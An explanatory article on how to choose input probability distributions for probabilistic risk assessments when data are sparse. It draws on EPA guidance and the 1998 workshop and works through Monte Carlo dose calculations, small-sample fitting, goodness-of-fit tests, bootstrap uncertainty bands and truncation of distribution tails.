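# Choosing input probability distributions when data are sparse or absent

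## What an input distribution is, and where the EPA's advice comes from

A risk assessment estimates how much harm a hazard may do, and to whom. Most risk assessments are calculations with several inputs, such as how much of a chemical the tap water contains and how much of that water people drink. In the simplest kind, the assessor gives every input a single number and gets a single number back. In a probabilistic assessment, at least one input is a probability distribution, a curve that shows which values the quantity can take and how likely they are, so the answer is also a distribution. A distribution used for an input is called an input distribution.

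Choosing an input distribution rarely causes trouble when there are thousands of good measurements, but assessors often have only a handful, or measurements from the wrong place, or none. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued and gathered advice on this problem in the late 1990s. The advice concerned chemicals in soil, water and food, but the problem arises wherever people assign probabilities to a model's inputs with little data. AI catastrophe models, which compute the probability of an AI-caused disaster from several input quantities, are a recent example.

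### A small exposure calculation

Suppose an assessor wants to know how much of a contaminant people take in each day from a town's tap water. The formula is short:

dose = concentration × intake ÷ body weight

A person who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks 1.2 litres of water a day, with 10 micrograms of the contaminant per litre, receives a dose of 0.17 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day. That figure may suit a typical resident, but it doesn't show the dose of a small person who drinks a lot.

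Monte Carlo analysis is the usual remedy. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) defines it as a computer method, dating from the 1940s, that approximates the solution of an equation or model by statistical sampling. The assessor first specifies a distribution for each of the three inputs. The computer then draws one value at random from each, puts the values into the formula and stores the dose. It repeats this, say, 10,000 times. The stored doses approximate the output distribution. When they are sorted from smallest to largest, the 9,500th is an estimate of the 95th percentile, the dose that only 5% of the draws exceed.

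This example uses invented numbers to show what the method adds. Each input has a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail and becomes a bell curve when you take the logarithm of the input.

| Input | Median | Range holding about two thirds of values | Share of the spread in the dose (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration (micrograms per litre) | 10 | 5 to 20 | 65% |
| Intake (litres per day) | 1.2 | 0.75 to 1.9 | 30% |
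| Body weight (kilograms) | 70 | 58 to 84 | 5% |

If the inputs are independent, algebra gives a median dose of 0.17 and a 95th percentile of 0.70, the values that a long simulation would approach. An assessor without a simulation might instead choose a cautious value for every input, say the 95th percentile of concentration and of intake and the 5th percentile of weight. These inputs give a dose of 1.57, which only about one draw in 200 exceeds. Combining cautious values produces a result far more cautious than any of the individual inputs, and the assessor cannot tell by how much. EPA therefore listed the need to disclose the bias in point estimates among the reasons for running a Monte Carlo analysis.

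The method's weakness is that its results depend on the distributions the assessor chooses. In the same example, suppose the assessor widens the concentration distribution so that two thirds of its values lie between 3.3 and 30, but keeps the median at 10. The median dose stays the same, but the 95th percentile rises from 0.70 to 1.25. EPA advised assessors always to run more simulations than they think necessary. This steadies the output, but it cannot show which figure is right, because every draw comes from the distribution the assessor chose at the start. The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent. If heavier people drink more water, intake and weight partly cancel in the formula, and the true spread of doses is narrower than the calculated one.

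### Variability and uncertainty

An input distribution can represent variability or uncertainty. Variability is real difference between people, places or times, such as the differences in adults' weights. Uncertainty is lack of knowledge, as when an assessor does not know the true average concentration in a well. Testing the well more often can reduce the uncertainty about its average. Weighing more residents gives a better description of how their weights vary but does not reduce the variation.

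A distribution for variability may look identical to one for uncertainty. EPA's *Risk Assessment Forum White Paper* (2014) describes the first as giving relative frequencies and the second as giving degrees of belief.

The difference changes what the assessor may conclude. Suppose everyone in the town drinks from one well, so the concentration distribution in the table expresses uncertainty about a single number, while intake and weight vary from person to person. The share of residents whose dose exceeds the 95th percentile of 0.70 then depends on the true concentration. It is about 8% if the concentration is 20, about 0.3% if it is 10, and practically zero if it is 5. The assessor therefore can't conclude that 5% of residents exceed 0.70, because the 5% is an average over the possible concentrations, weighted by how strongly the assessor believes in each.

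A nested simulation, or two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis, is one way to separate variability from uncertainty. An outer loop draws a value for each uncertain quantity, and an inner loop draws many people while holding those values fixed. The result is a family of curves instead of one. EPA considered the separation necessary for accountability and transparency but let assessors decide case by case how to do it. Many quantities must be treated as both variable and uncertain. For example, a survey of 20 residents shows that water intake varies, but the assessor is still unsure how much it varies across the whole town. EPA also warned that ordinary data analysis tends to understate uncertainty, because it counts only the random error within a data set, and to overstate variability, because it counts measurement errors as differences between people.

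EPA distinguished uncertainty about the value of an input from uncertainty about the model (the formula may be wrong) and about the scenario (the assessor may have overlooked a way that people are exposed). Widening an input's distribution does not account for an exposure pathway left out of the assessment.

EPA's glossary in the *Guiding Principles* included both the frequentist view of probability, as the long-run frequency of an event in repeated trials, and the Bayesian or subjective view, as a person's degree of belief given some state of knowledge. EPA acknowledged there that exposure assessors rarely have complete and directly representative data, and that their inferences without such data are inherently subjective. It therefore demanded an account of where each distribution came from, but it did not demand that every distribution be based on observations alone.

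### The documents of 1996 to 1999

EPA had historically based its assessments on point estimates and described uncertainty mostly in words. In May 1996 the agency's Risk Assessment Forum, a group of about 30 EPA scientists who work on difficult questions of method, brought together Monte Carlo practitioners from inside and outside the agency to work on principles for preparing and reviewing Monte Carlo analyses. EPA's *Summary Report for the Workshop on Monte Carlo Analysis* (1996) records the meeting. A technical panel of the Forum then wrote the sixteen principles that EPA published as the *Guiding Principles* in March 1997.

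The third principle, the most relevant here, is that the assessor should base the choice of a distribution on everything known about the quantity. This includes qualitative knowledge, such as whether some mechanism suggests a particular shape, what the limits are, and whether the values are skewed and in which direction. Where data on an important input are limited, EPA advised choosing the "widest distributional family consistent with the state of knowledge" and testing whether the conclusions change with the shape. EPA offered all sixteen principles as a minimum set of good practices and stated that they were not detailed technical guidance.

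The policy followed on 15 May 1997, signed by Fred Hansen, the agency's Deputy Administrator. Hansen told senior staff in the covering memorandum, *Use of Probabilistic Techniques (Including Monte Carlo Analysis) in Risk Assessment* (1997), that the agency had lacked a clear position. EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997) states the position in one sentence: techniques such as Monte Carlo analysis, "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions", can be viable tools for analysing variability and uncertainty.

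It comes with eight conditions for acceptance. The second requires the assessor to discuss how well the data represent the population under study, and the fourth concerns correlations between inputs. The fifth bears most directly on input distributions. The assessor must present each one in tables and graphs and separate variability from uncertainty where possible, and EPA wrote that the "selection of distributions is to be explained and justified".

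EPA did not define "adequate" or "credible" in the policy, and people can read the sentence as more permissive or more restrictive than it is. It approves Monte Carlo analysis only when the assessor can defend the data and assumptions, but it does not forbid distributions that lack good data. In the appendix to the *Guiding Principles*, EPA accepted crude ranges and shapes for screening, the early stage when an assessor only wants to learn which inputs matter. How much support a distribution needs depends on how the assessor will use the answer.

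The policy was narrower than later citations might suggest. EPA did not recommend probabilistic analysis for every decision and favoured starting with simple calculations. For human health, it also excluded dose-response evaluation, the step that relates a dose to the harm it causes, until further study. EPA declared that the policy and its guidance create no legal rights or obligations and set no binding norm, and it kept discretion over each decision. Hansen's memorandum, however, made the conditions a baseline that an analysis had to meet before the agency would accept it for further review, so in practice they constrained those who submitted assessments and hardly constrained EPA.

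The question of how to justify a distribution remained. In the summer of 1997 another panel of the Forum began to draft a framework for selecting input distributions. The draft emphasized parametric distributions, which are named curves, such as the lognormal, that a few numbers define completely. Twelve outside experts commented on it that September. They asked for more on empirical distributions, in which the sample itself serves as the distribution, and urged EPA to release the framework as soon as possible. EPA then had the Research Triangle Institute, a research contractor, try the framework on drinking-water intake, inhalation rate and length of residence, three quantities from EPA's handbook of exposure data. The trial raised two sets of difficulties, one about whether the data represented the people under assessment and the other about when to fit a curve instead of using the sample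 as it stood.

Those difficulties were the agenda of a workshop at EPA's New York offices on 21 and 22 April 1998. Christopher Frey chaired it, and the 21 participants included statisticians, toxicologists, engineers and chemists from industry, universities and government. EPA's *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions For Probabilistic Assessments* (1999) records their discussions and is the fullest account of how practitioners of the time reasoned about sparse data. They discussed the weakness of formal goodness-of-fit tests and the problems with truncating a distribution's tail, among other topics, and several participants insisted that it is acceptable to state what one does not know.

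Although that report has an EPA cover, EPA stated in the introduction that it "does not represent Agency guidance". A contractor, Eastern Research Group, wrote it as a general record of the discussions, and the notice at the front attributes the statements to individual participants and disclaims any position of the agency. It is therefore a mistake to cite the report for what "EPA recommends", but it is good evidence of what 21 experienced people thought, including where they disagreed.

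### What became of the framework

EPA seems never to have issued the framework in final form. The closest document is EPA's *Options For Development Of Parametric Probability Distributions For Exposure Factors* (2000), which presents a system developed by the Research Triangle Institute for fitting curves to handbook data. It uses the same three test cases as the trial, compares eight families of curves and makes recommendations about which fit best. This helps assessors who have survey data to fit, but is of little use without such data.

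Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Development and evaluation of probability density functions* describes efforts in 1998 and 1999 to supply EPA with default distributions for common exposure quantities and to rank how robust they were. In December 2001, EPA's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites published its own manual, *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund*, Volume III, Part A. Unlike the workshop report, the manual is actual guidance, and one of its appendices covers selecting and fitting distributions. Under the manual, the assessor begins with a point estimate and goes on to a probabilistic analysis only if the result could affect the decision, and EPA asks for a work plan before that analysis starts. The manual too has a disclaimer that it cannot impose legally binding requirements on EPA, the states or the companies concerned. After its release, Lawrence Berkeley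 National Laboratory was still helping EPA develop a consistent way to judge whether the input distributions in a submitted assessment were adequate.

The 2014 white paper, which Frey co-led, is broader and looser. In it, EPA described where probabilistic methods can help a decision and collected sixteen case studies, several based on expert judgment, but declined to prescribe a specific approach.

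EPA still posts its documents from the 1990s. It last updated the page for the 1997 policy on 1 August 2025. On the page for the *Guiding Principles*, updated in August 2024, EPA continues to describe them as preliminary guidance and a minimum set. On the page for the workshop report, updated on 20 January 2026, EPA still says the workshop "will assist EPA in developing a framework and guidance". Nearly 28 years after the workshop, an assessor with poor data has general principles, a manual for waste sites and a record of expert discussion, but no agency-wide procedure for choosing the distribution.

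### How little an assessor may have to go on

"Sparse data" covers several different situations. The assessor of the town's water may have a dozen tests of the well itself, and must decide what curve, if any, this small but directly relevant sample supports. For water intake, there may be a large national survey but no local data, and people in a hot town, or one with foul-tasting water, may drink more or less than people elsewhere. Another assessor may know only a range, such as that the fraction of a chemical the body absorbs must lie between 0 and 1. In other cases, no relevant measurements exist and the only source is expert opinion, as with the judgments of future sea-level rise in EPA's case studies.

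EPA's *Guiding Principles* gives advice for inputs with different amounts of supporting information, including those for which nobody has measurements, a defensible range or an informed opinion. It allows assessors to describe hard-to-measure sources of uncertainty in words, provided they disclose which uncertainties the calculation covers and which it leaves out.

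## Fitting a distribution to a small sample and testing the fit

An assessor with a dozen tests of the town's well can use the measurements as an empirical distribution or fit a parametric one by adjusting the parameters of a chosen curve to match them. With so few measurements, the two distributions can give very different probabilities for values larger than any in the sample, which are often the values a risk assessor cares about most.

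### Using the measurements as they stand

An empirical distribution gives each of the n observations a probability of 1/n. Its cumulative form is

F(x) = (number of observations no larger than x) ÷ n

and its graph is a staircase that climbs by 1/n at each observation. During a Monte Carlo analysis the computer picks one observation at random, uses it, puts it back and picks again. The assessor does not have to assume any shape, and the distribution has exactly the same mean as the sample.

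The computer can never draw a value above the largest observation, though. In an issue paper for the 1998 workshop, EPA pointed out that this ceiling can be unrealistic, because a second sample of the same size would have an even chance of including a new maximum. More generally, after n observations, the chance that at least one of the next N exceeds all of the first n is N/(N + n). After 12 tests of the well, the chance that another 120 would include a higher reading is 91%.

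Because an empirical distribution stops at the largest observed value, its mean is affected too. When a quantity has a long upper tail, a typical small sample contains none of the rare, very large values that pull up the true mean, so the empirical distribution has too low a mean and too little spread.

Some assessors join the steps of the empirical distribution with straight lines, add a plausible minimum and maximum, or replace the top 5 or 10% with an exponential curve. The experts EPA surveyed for the issue paper mostly disliked these adjustments. One objected that adding limits by judgment defeats the purpose of using the data alone. Another called the exponential tail arbitrary, although a colleague liked it where extreme value theory supported it. EPA found it unclear why the same experts were comfortable with parametric curves, which also fill the gaps between data points and extend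 beyond the data. The complaint is fair, because a lognormal extends the tail by a rule built into its formula, and the assessor may never have checked whether that rule suits the quantity.

### Choosing a family and fitting it

The best reason for choosing a family of distributions is knowledge of the process that produces the values. In a draft on selecting distributions for pesticide assessments, EPA (1998) gave the example of a lettuce containing a pesticide that does not break down. Each week the leaves grow by a random proportion, so the concentration falls by a random factor. After many weeks, the concentration equals its starting value multiplied by all these factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution, so the concentration is roughly lognormal.

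If events occur independently at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none for t hours is e^(−rt). That is also the chance that the wait for the next event exceeds t hours, so the waiting times follow an exponential distribution. The total wait for several such events follows a gamma distribution.

In the issue paper, EPA considered arguments like these rare for any particular exposure quantity. It also noted that a result that holds for very many random factors may very poorly describe a process with only a few. Experts can also disagree about the mechanism. When one workshop participant mentioned an assessment that treated radon levels as lognormal, another replied that the levels were probably a mixture of several normal distributions, and that an assessor who missed this could grossly underestimate the risk in the places with the most radon.

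Even without a known mechanism to suggest a family, the assessor can rule some out. EPA noted in the *Guiding Principles* that a lognormal makes no sense for an absorbed fraction, because a fraction cannot exceed 1 and a lognormal has no upper limit. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so a sample in which the two differ greatly is unlikely to have come from one.

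Once the assessor has chosen a family of distributions, they usually set its parameters by maximum likelihood. The likelihood of any trial set of parameter values is the product of the curve's heights (its probability densities) at the observations. The best-fitting parameters are those that make this product largest.

For the exponential with mean b, the height at x is (1/b)e^(−x/b). The logarithm of the likelihood for n observations is

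−n ln b − (sum of the observations) ÷ b

and setting its slope to zero gives b = (sum of the observations) ÷ n. The maximum-likelihood exponential is therefore the one with the same mean as the sample. For a lognormal, the assessor takes the logarithm of every observation and uses the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms.

The method finds the best member of a family that the assessor has already picked, so it will return a best exponential even for data that look nothing like an exponential. Its good reputation comes mostly from how it behaves in large samples, and one of the experts in EPA's survey warned against relying on it with small samples unless the assessor has checked that it suits them.

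### How much the choice changes

EPA's issue paper compared the two approaches on 90 measurements of air exchange, the number of times per hour that fresh air replaces the air in a room. The parametric curve was a Weibull distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities.

| Air changes per hour | Sample | Empirical distribution (25,000 draws) | Fitted Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
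| 5th percentile | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 95th percentile | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.65 |

The means agree, but the Weibull's 95th percentile is 21% above the sample's. The lower end may matter more, because indoor pollutants build up where the air changes slowly. If a pollutant's concentration is inversely proportional to air exchange, a room at the Weibull's 5th percentile has a concentration 51% higher than a room at the sample's 5th percentile. The empirical distribution necessarily reproduces the sample better, but that does not mean it describes the unmeasured rooms better.

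Differences of this size can change a decision. One workshop participant described fitting several parametric and non-parametric distributions to data on how much soil people swallow. The choice of distribution changed the cleanup goals, which set how much of a contaminant may stay in the ground, by a factor of two to three. A stricter goal means digging up and treating more soil, which costs more.

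The 21 experts generally treated the choice between an empirical and a fitted distribution as a matter of preference, and asked EPA not to write rigid rules. Some preferred the empirical distribution for large samples, and one gave the example of a data set with 12,000 points. Another would have summarised the same data with a curve if it fitted reasonably well.

### What a small sample shows about rare values

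Suppose an assessor has 100 independent observations and wants to estimate the 99th percentile. Each observation has a 99% chance of falling below the true 99th percentile, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 observations, and even then the assessor can be fairly confident only of having at least one value from the top 1%. One of the experts in EPA's survey gave this calculation in reply to a colleague who thought 100 points were enough for the 99th percentile.

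The same arithmetic applies to less extreme percentiles. A sample of ten observations has about a 60% chance of including none from the top 5% of the distribution, and it takes 59 observations to reduce that chance to 5%. How much data an assessor needs therefore depends on the percentile in question.

A parametric distribution fitted to a sample of ten gives an estimate of the 99th percentile, but that estimate depends largely on the distribution family chosen. One expert at the workshop held that assessors know nothing beyond the data. Another disagreed and suggested looking at larger data sets on similar quantities, which can show how the tail tends to behave. This is sensible, but it needs a separate argument that the quantities are similar.

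The bootstrap shows how uncertain a fitted distribution is. Frey, the workshop's chair, demonstrated it on nine measurements of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Frey first fitted a lognormal distribution by matching moments, an alternative to maximum likelihood, so that it had the same mean and variance as the sample. The computer then drew nine random values from the fitted curve, as if repeating the survey, and fitted a new curve to them. It did this 2,000 times. The spread of the 2,000 curves at any percentile shows how much the estimate of that percentile could vary by chance from sample to sample. The resulting bands were wide, and widest in the tails.

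Frey repeated the exercise with a normal distribution. The band at the upper end became narrower, but the lower tail included negative concentrations, which are impossible. An empirical distribution would have stopped at the highest and lowest of the nine measurements.

Each set of bands assumes that its family is correct and measures only the error from having nine observations instead of many, so the narrower band from the normal distribution does not mean that Frey knew more about high concentrations. The bands also depend on which nine observations were drawn. The chance that nine observations all lie below the true 90th percentile is 39%, and when that happens the fitted curve and most of the simulated samples drawn from it are likely to be too low. A bootstrap band is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of the uncertainty than a full one. It is still useful because it often shows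 that two families are indistinguishable in practice. Workshop participants observed that the bands for a lognormal and a gamma will typically overlap at the upper percentiles, so a visible difference between the two curves there may mean little.

### Three tests of fit

A goodness-of-fit test measures how far a sample departs from a proposed distribution. The assessor assumes the distribution is right and calculates how often random samples from it would depart at least that far. If they would do so less than, say, 5% of the time (the significance level), the assessor rejects the distribution. Passing the test does not prove that a distribution is right, because many others may pass too.

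EPA's pesticide draft includes an invented sample of 25 pesticide residues in tomatoes, ranging from 53.6 to 267.7 parts per million, that is useful for showing how the tests work.

For the chi-square test, the assessor divides the range into bins and compares the number of observations in each with the number the fitted curve predicts. EPA used five bins, each of which should hold a fifth of the fitted lognormal, or 5 of the 25 residues. The actual counts were 6, 4, 6, 5 and 4. For each bin, the assessor squares the difference between the actual and predicted counts and divides by the predicted count. This gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8. With five bins and two fitted parameters, a total above 4.6 would arise by chance only 10% of the time, so EPA did not reject the lognormal. The result depends on the number and placement of the bins.

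The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. The assessor draws the sample's staircase and the cumulative curve on the same graph and finds the largest vertical gap. For the tomatoes, this gap is 0.15, at 80.3, where the staircase has reached 40% and the lognormal only 25%. With 25 observations, the cut-off at the 5% level would be 0.26 if the assessor had specified the curve completely in advance. A curve fitted to the same observations lies closer to them, so the proper cut-off is lower, about 0.17, and an assessor who uses the table for pre-specified curves will accept fitted curves too easily.

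Gaps tend to be small in the tails, where the staircase and the fitted curve both approach 0 or 1, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test mainly detects a poor fit near the middle. The Anderson–Darling test corrects for this. The assessor squares the gap at every point, divides the square by F(1 − F), where F is the height of the fitted cumulative curve, averages the result over the whole curve and multiplies by the sample size n. Since F(1 − F) is close to zero at both ends, a small gap there gets a large weight.

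The next table adds a rival, a normal distribution fitted to the same 25 residues. It is a poor choice. It gives a 1.2% chance of a negative residue, and only about 1 chance in 700 of a residue above 267.7, a value that turned up in a sample of 25. (The chi-square figure for the lognormal uses the curve in EPA's draft, which is slightly wider than the one behind the other two figures.)

| Test | Lognormal | Normal | Reject above (5% level) |
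|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, five bins | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Anderson–Darling | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The well-fitting lognormal and the poorly fitting normal have identical scores on the chi-square test. Both also pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, though the normal only barely does. The assessor rejects the normal and keeps the lognormal based on the Anderson–Darling test. EPA reached the same conclusion in the draft using the Shapiro–Wilk test, a specialised test for normality.

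A test's power is the chance that it will reject a wrong curve. In the *Guiding Principles*, EPA rated the chi-square test as low in power and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as somewhat better, and the tomato example is consistent with a low rating for chi-square. However, *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) found the opposite order when it compared eleven methods on continuous data with two measurements per observation. Two forms of the chi-square test had the highest average power, at 79% and 76%, while versions of Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling averaged 48% and 46%. Which test works best depends on the data and on how the proposed curve is wrong, which the assessor usually does not know.

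### Why almost any curve passes with ten observations

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test becomes stricter as the sample grows. With 10 observations, a fully specified distribution passes at the 5% level if its cumulative curve stays within about 0.41 of the empirical cumulative distribution everywhere. The limit falls to about 0.13 with 100 observations and about 0.043 with 1,000.

A gap of 0.41 is very large. Imagine a curve on which ten observations fall at the 6th, 12th, 18th percentile and so on, up to the 60th. This curve places 40% of all values above the largest observation. If the curve were correct, the chance of all ten observations falling below the 60th percentile would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The curve is implausible, but it passes because its largest gap is 0.40. It also passes the Anderson–Darling test, with a score of 2.0 against a cut-off of about 2.5.

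No real quantity follows a textbook curve exactly, so with many thousands of observations a test will detect departures far too small to affect any decision. Workshop participants described cases in which a few strange points made a test reject a curve that otherwise looked plausible. A test may also reject a curve for fitting badly at the low end when the assessor needs only the high end. The participants were comfortable keeping such a curve, provided the assessor explains why it failed.

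One participant pointed out that the two problems together give companies an incentive to collect little data, because a small sample is the easiest way to satisfy a regulator who insists that every curve pass a test.

For small and medium samples, EPA advised treating goodness-of-fit tests as a systematic way to detect gross differences. That seems about right, because it takes a large discrepancy to fail a test with ten observations, so a failure is informative but a pass means very little.

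### Picking the winner from a long list

Software makes it easy to fit every available distribution family to the data, rank the fits by a test score, and report that the top curve "was not rejected at the 5% level". In the *Guiding Principles*, EPA called this practice "statistically incorrect" and told assessors to avoid it.

The 5% applies only when the assessor tests one curve chosen beforehand. If a program fits twenty curves to the same data, the best of them will usually pass, whether or not any of the twenty is right. In a small sample, the ranking of the curves may also depend on one or two observations.

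Comparing fits also favours complicated curves. When a simpler curve is a special case of a more complicated one, the complicated curve's best fit can never have a lower likelihood. David Burmaster, one of the workshop's experts, went further in comments afterwards, saying that a curve with more parameters will always fit better. He suggested comparing nested curves by the ratio of their likelihoods and accepting an extra parameter only if it improves the fit enough. In large samples, the usual rule at the 5% level is that the logarithm of the likelihood must rise by at least 1.9.

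### Plots, and the case for a number

The workshop's experts all agreed that an assessor should look at the data and the fitted curve together, and that this matters more than any test score. In a quantile–quantile plot, a common tool for this, the assessor sorts the observations and plots each one against the value the curve predicts for its rank. If the curve fits, the points lie close to a straight line. This plot makes departures in the tails easy to see, while a probability–probability plot, which compares cumulative probabilities, shows departures in the middle more clearly. Unlike a single score, either plot shows where the curve fits poorly and in which direction.

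Lawrence Myers, a statistician at the Research Triangle Institute who attended as an observer, was less comfortable with judging fit by eye. He agreed that many of the tests work badly, but in an adversarial setting such as a courtroom he would rather defend a distribution chosen with a quantitative method than one chosen by looking at a graph, because the opposing lawyer can ask why the analyst thought the points looked straight. One respondent to EPA's survey was concerned about comparability, since professional judgments differ and an agency that wants to compare thousands of waste sites cannot have each assessor fit curves by eye in a different way.

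One of the experts replied to Myers with a worry about "fishing", in which an assessor in a dispute tries one test after another until one gives a favourable result. A test result looks more objective than a graph, but not if the assessor was free to choose which result to report. Fishing would be easy with the tomato data, because somebody who wanted the normal distribution, with its lower upper tail, could report the chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov results and leave out the Anderson–Darling.

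Burmaster and Barry Ryan, another of the experts, wrote to the group after the meeting to oppose any official minimum score. Ryan argued that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which relies on the single largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, would reject nearly every curve and leave assessors with only the empirical distribution. That could happen with large surveys, but with a dozen observations a minimum score would exclude hardly any curves and would mainly lend authority to whichever one the assessor had picked.

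EPA warned in the pesticide draft that plots can be highly misleading when there are few data. Ten points drawn from a lognormal distribution often fall well off the line on a lognormal plot, and ten from some other distribution may fall close to it. An assessor can guard against this by plotting a few simulated samples of the same size, drawn from the fitted distribution, beside the real one. If the real plot does not stand out, it provides no visual evidence against the fitted distribution. The workshop also suggested having several trained people read a plot, as doctors do with X-rays.

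### More recent advice

Myers objected that goodness-of-fit tests check whether a curve is exactly right, which nobody expects, and proposed testing whether the truth is "sufficiently close" to the family, an idea Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann worked on in the 1950s. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a procedure in the same spirit for logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. The analyst uses the bootstrap to estimate how often a standard test would reject the model in samples of a fixed, moderate size, and keeps the model if rejections would be rare. The analyst then no longer rejects a model for trivial faults just because the data set is huge, but may overlook faults that matter. The procedure does not help someone who has only ten observations.

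Printed cut-offs for goodness-of-fit tests often rest on approximations that hold only for large samples. For small samples, assessors can now easily compute their own cut-offs by simulation. *Goodness-of-fit Tests for Combined Unilateral and Bilateral Data* (2025) compared six ways of testing models of paired organs, found that they differed most when samples were small, and advised considering exact calculations or the bootstrap. The bootstrap also works for a single input distribution. The assessor fits the curve, simulates thousands of samples of the same size from it, refits the curve to each and records the test statistic every time. If the statistic from the real data is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, the assessor rejects the curve. This method accounts for the sample size and the fitted parameters without a printed table, but a small sample may still not reveal a poor fit.

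To choose between distributions that have not been ruled out, statisticians now often compare their likelihoods and add a penalty for each parameter. The best-known method is Akaike's information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the maximum likelihood; lower is better. A correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the sample size. With nine observations, like Frey's, a third parameter must raise ln L by 2.4 to justify including it, compared with 1 in a very large sample. For the 25 tomato residues, the lognormal and the normal both have two parameters, so the penalties cancel, and the likelihood of the lognormal is about 60 times that of the normal. This is a much clearer result than the tie on the chi-square test. But the criterion only ranks the candidates, so the top-ranked distribution may still fit poorly.

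Often several curves remain plausible, and no statistic can show which is right. One respondent to EPA's survey recommended running the whole calculation with each of the two, three or four most plausible curves to see whether the decision changes. If the assessor had kept both tomato curves, the 99th percentile would have been 234 parts per million under the normal and 275 under the lognormal. The choice of curve would not affect the decision if the safety limit were 400, but it would if the limit were 250. The assessor would then need to measure more tomatoes or find a reason from outside the sample to prefer one curve.

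## Cutting off implausible values

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so an assessor who fits one to a dozen water tests and samples from it enough times will eventually draw a concentration higher than any well could have. The usual remedy is to truncate the distribution, which means cutting it off at a limit and rescaling the rest so that its total probability is one again.

### What a cut does to the distribution

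Let f be the original density and F the cumulative distribution. If the assessor keeps only the values between a and b, the truncated density is

g(x) = f(x) ÷ [F(b) − F(a)] for x between a and b

and zero everywhere else. The divisor is the probability that the original distribution gave to the range. If that was 99%, every density inside the range rises by about 1%. In a simulation the computer can get the same result by throwing away any draw outside the limits and drawing again.

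The top 1% of a distribution can matter a lot when the tail is long. In the issue paper for the 1998 workshop, EPA used a lognormal with a geometric mean of 100, which is also its median, and a geometric standard deviation of 3, which puts about two thirds of the values between 33 and 300. The top 1% of values start at about 1,290 and average about 2,000, so they supply 11% of the distribution's mean.

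| | No cut | Cut at 99.9th percentile (2,980) | Cut at 99th percentile (1,290) | Cut at 95th percentile (609) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 183 | 179 | 164 | 136 |
| Variance, as a share of the original | 100% | 75% | 45% | 20% |
| New 90th percentile | 409 | 406 | 387 | 320 |
| New 99th percentile | 1,290 | 1,240 | 957 | 554 |

The mean after an upper cut is the old mean × Φ(z − s) ÷ Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, s is the standard deviation of the logarithms (ln 3, or 1.10), and z is the number of those standard deviations by which the cut lies above the mean logarithm. For the 99th percentile, z is 2.33, which gives 183 × 0.890 ÷ 0.99 = 164. The variance falls much further, by 55%, because it depends on squared distances from the mean.

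Truncating a curve after matching it to the sample's mean therefore undoes part of the fit. An assessor can avoid this by choosing the limits first and then fitting the truncated density g instead of f.

### Censored data and bounded curves

Truncation is easy to confuse with censoring, which leaves the exact values of some measurements unknown. For example, a laboratory that cannot detect concentrations below 33 micrograms per litre reports a sample with a lower concentration only as "below 33". The assessor still knows how many such samples there were. In the *Guiding Principles*, EPA told assessors to check whether detection limits had censored their data.

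If concentrations follow EPA's lognormal, about 16% of the samples fall below the limit of 33. An assessor who drops them gets a median of about 125 instead of 100. The correct treatment under maximum likelihood is to keep each one and use F(33), the probability of a value below the limit, in place of the density used for a measured sample.

An assessor can also avoid truncation by choosing a family with built-in limits. The beta distribution runs from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to x^(p−1)(1 − x)^(q−1), where p and q set the shape. It suits quantities such as the fraction of a chemical that the body absorbs.

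Suppose the evidence suggests a median absorbed fraction of 0.5 and the assessor uses a lognormal with a geometric standard deviation of 2. This distribution gives a 16% chance of absorbing more than the whole dose. Cutting it off at 1 removes the impossible values but lowers the median to 0.435 and makes the density stop abruptly at 1. A beta distribution with p and q both equal to 2.6 keeps the median at 0.5, has a standard deviation of 0.2 and falls smoothly to zero at both ends.

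An assessor can rescale a beta distribution to cover any other finite range, but somebody has to supply the end points because the distribution doesn't determine them.

### The disagreement at the workshop

Frey, summarizing the workshop for EPA, wrote that most of the experts seemed to see truncation as a last resort. They reasoned that a distribution that needs truncating may be the wrong choice, and that the assessor should try one with a lighter tail.

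One participant asked whether truncating a lognormal invalidates the justification for using it. That depends on the justification. If the assessor picked the lognormal only because it matched the middle of the data, there was little justification to begin with. If the choice was based on a mechanism, that mechanism may also imply a limit. In the lettuce example from EPA's pesticide draft, growth can only dilute the pesticide, so the concentration can never exceed its starting value. The lognormal approximation allows higher values, and truncating it at the starting value would follow from the same reasoning that suggested the lognormal.

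Another expert said that assessors commonly cut distributions at two or three standard deviations to avoid simulating 1,500-pound people. For a normal distribution, cutting both sides at two standard deviations removes 4.6% of the values and reduces the variance by 23%. Cutting at three removes 0.3% of the values and reduces the variance by 3%.

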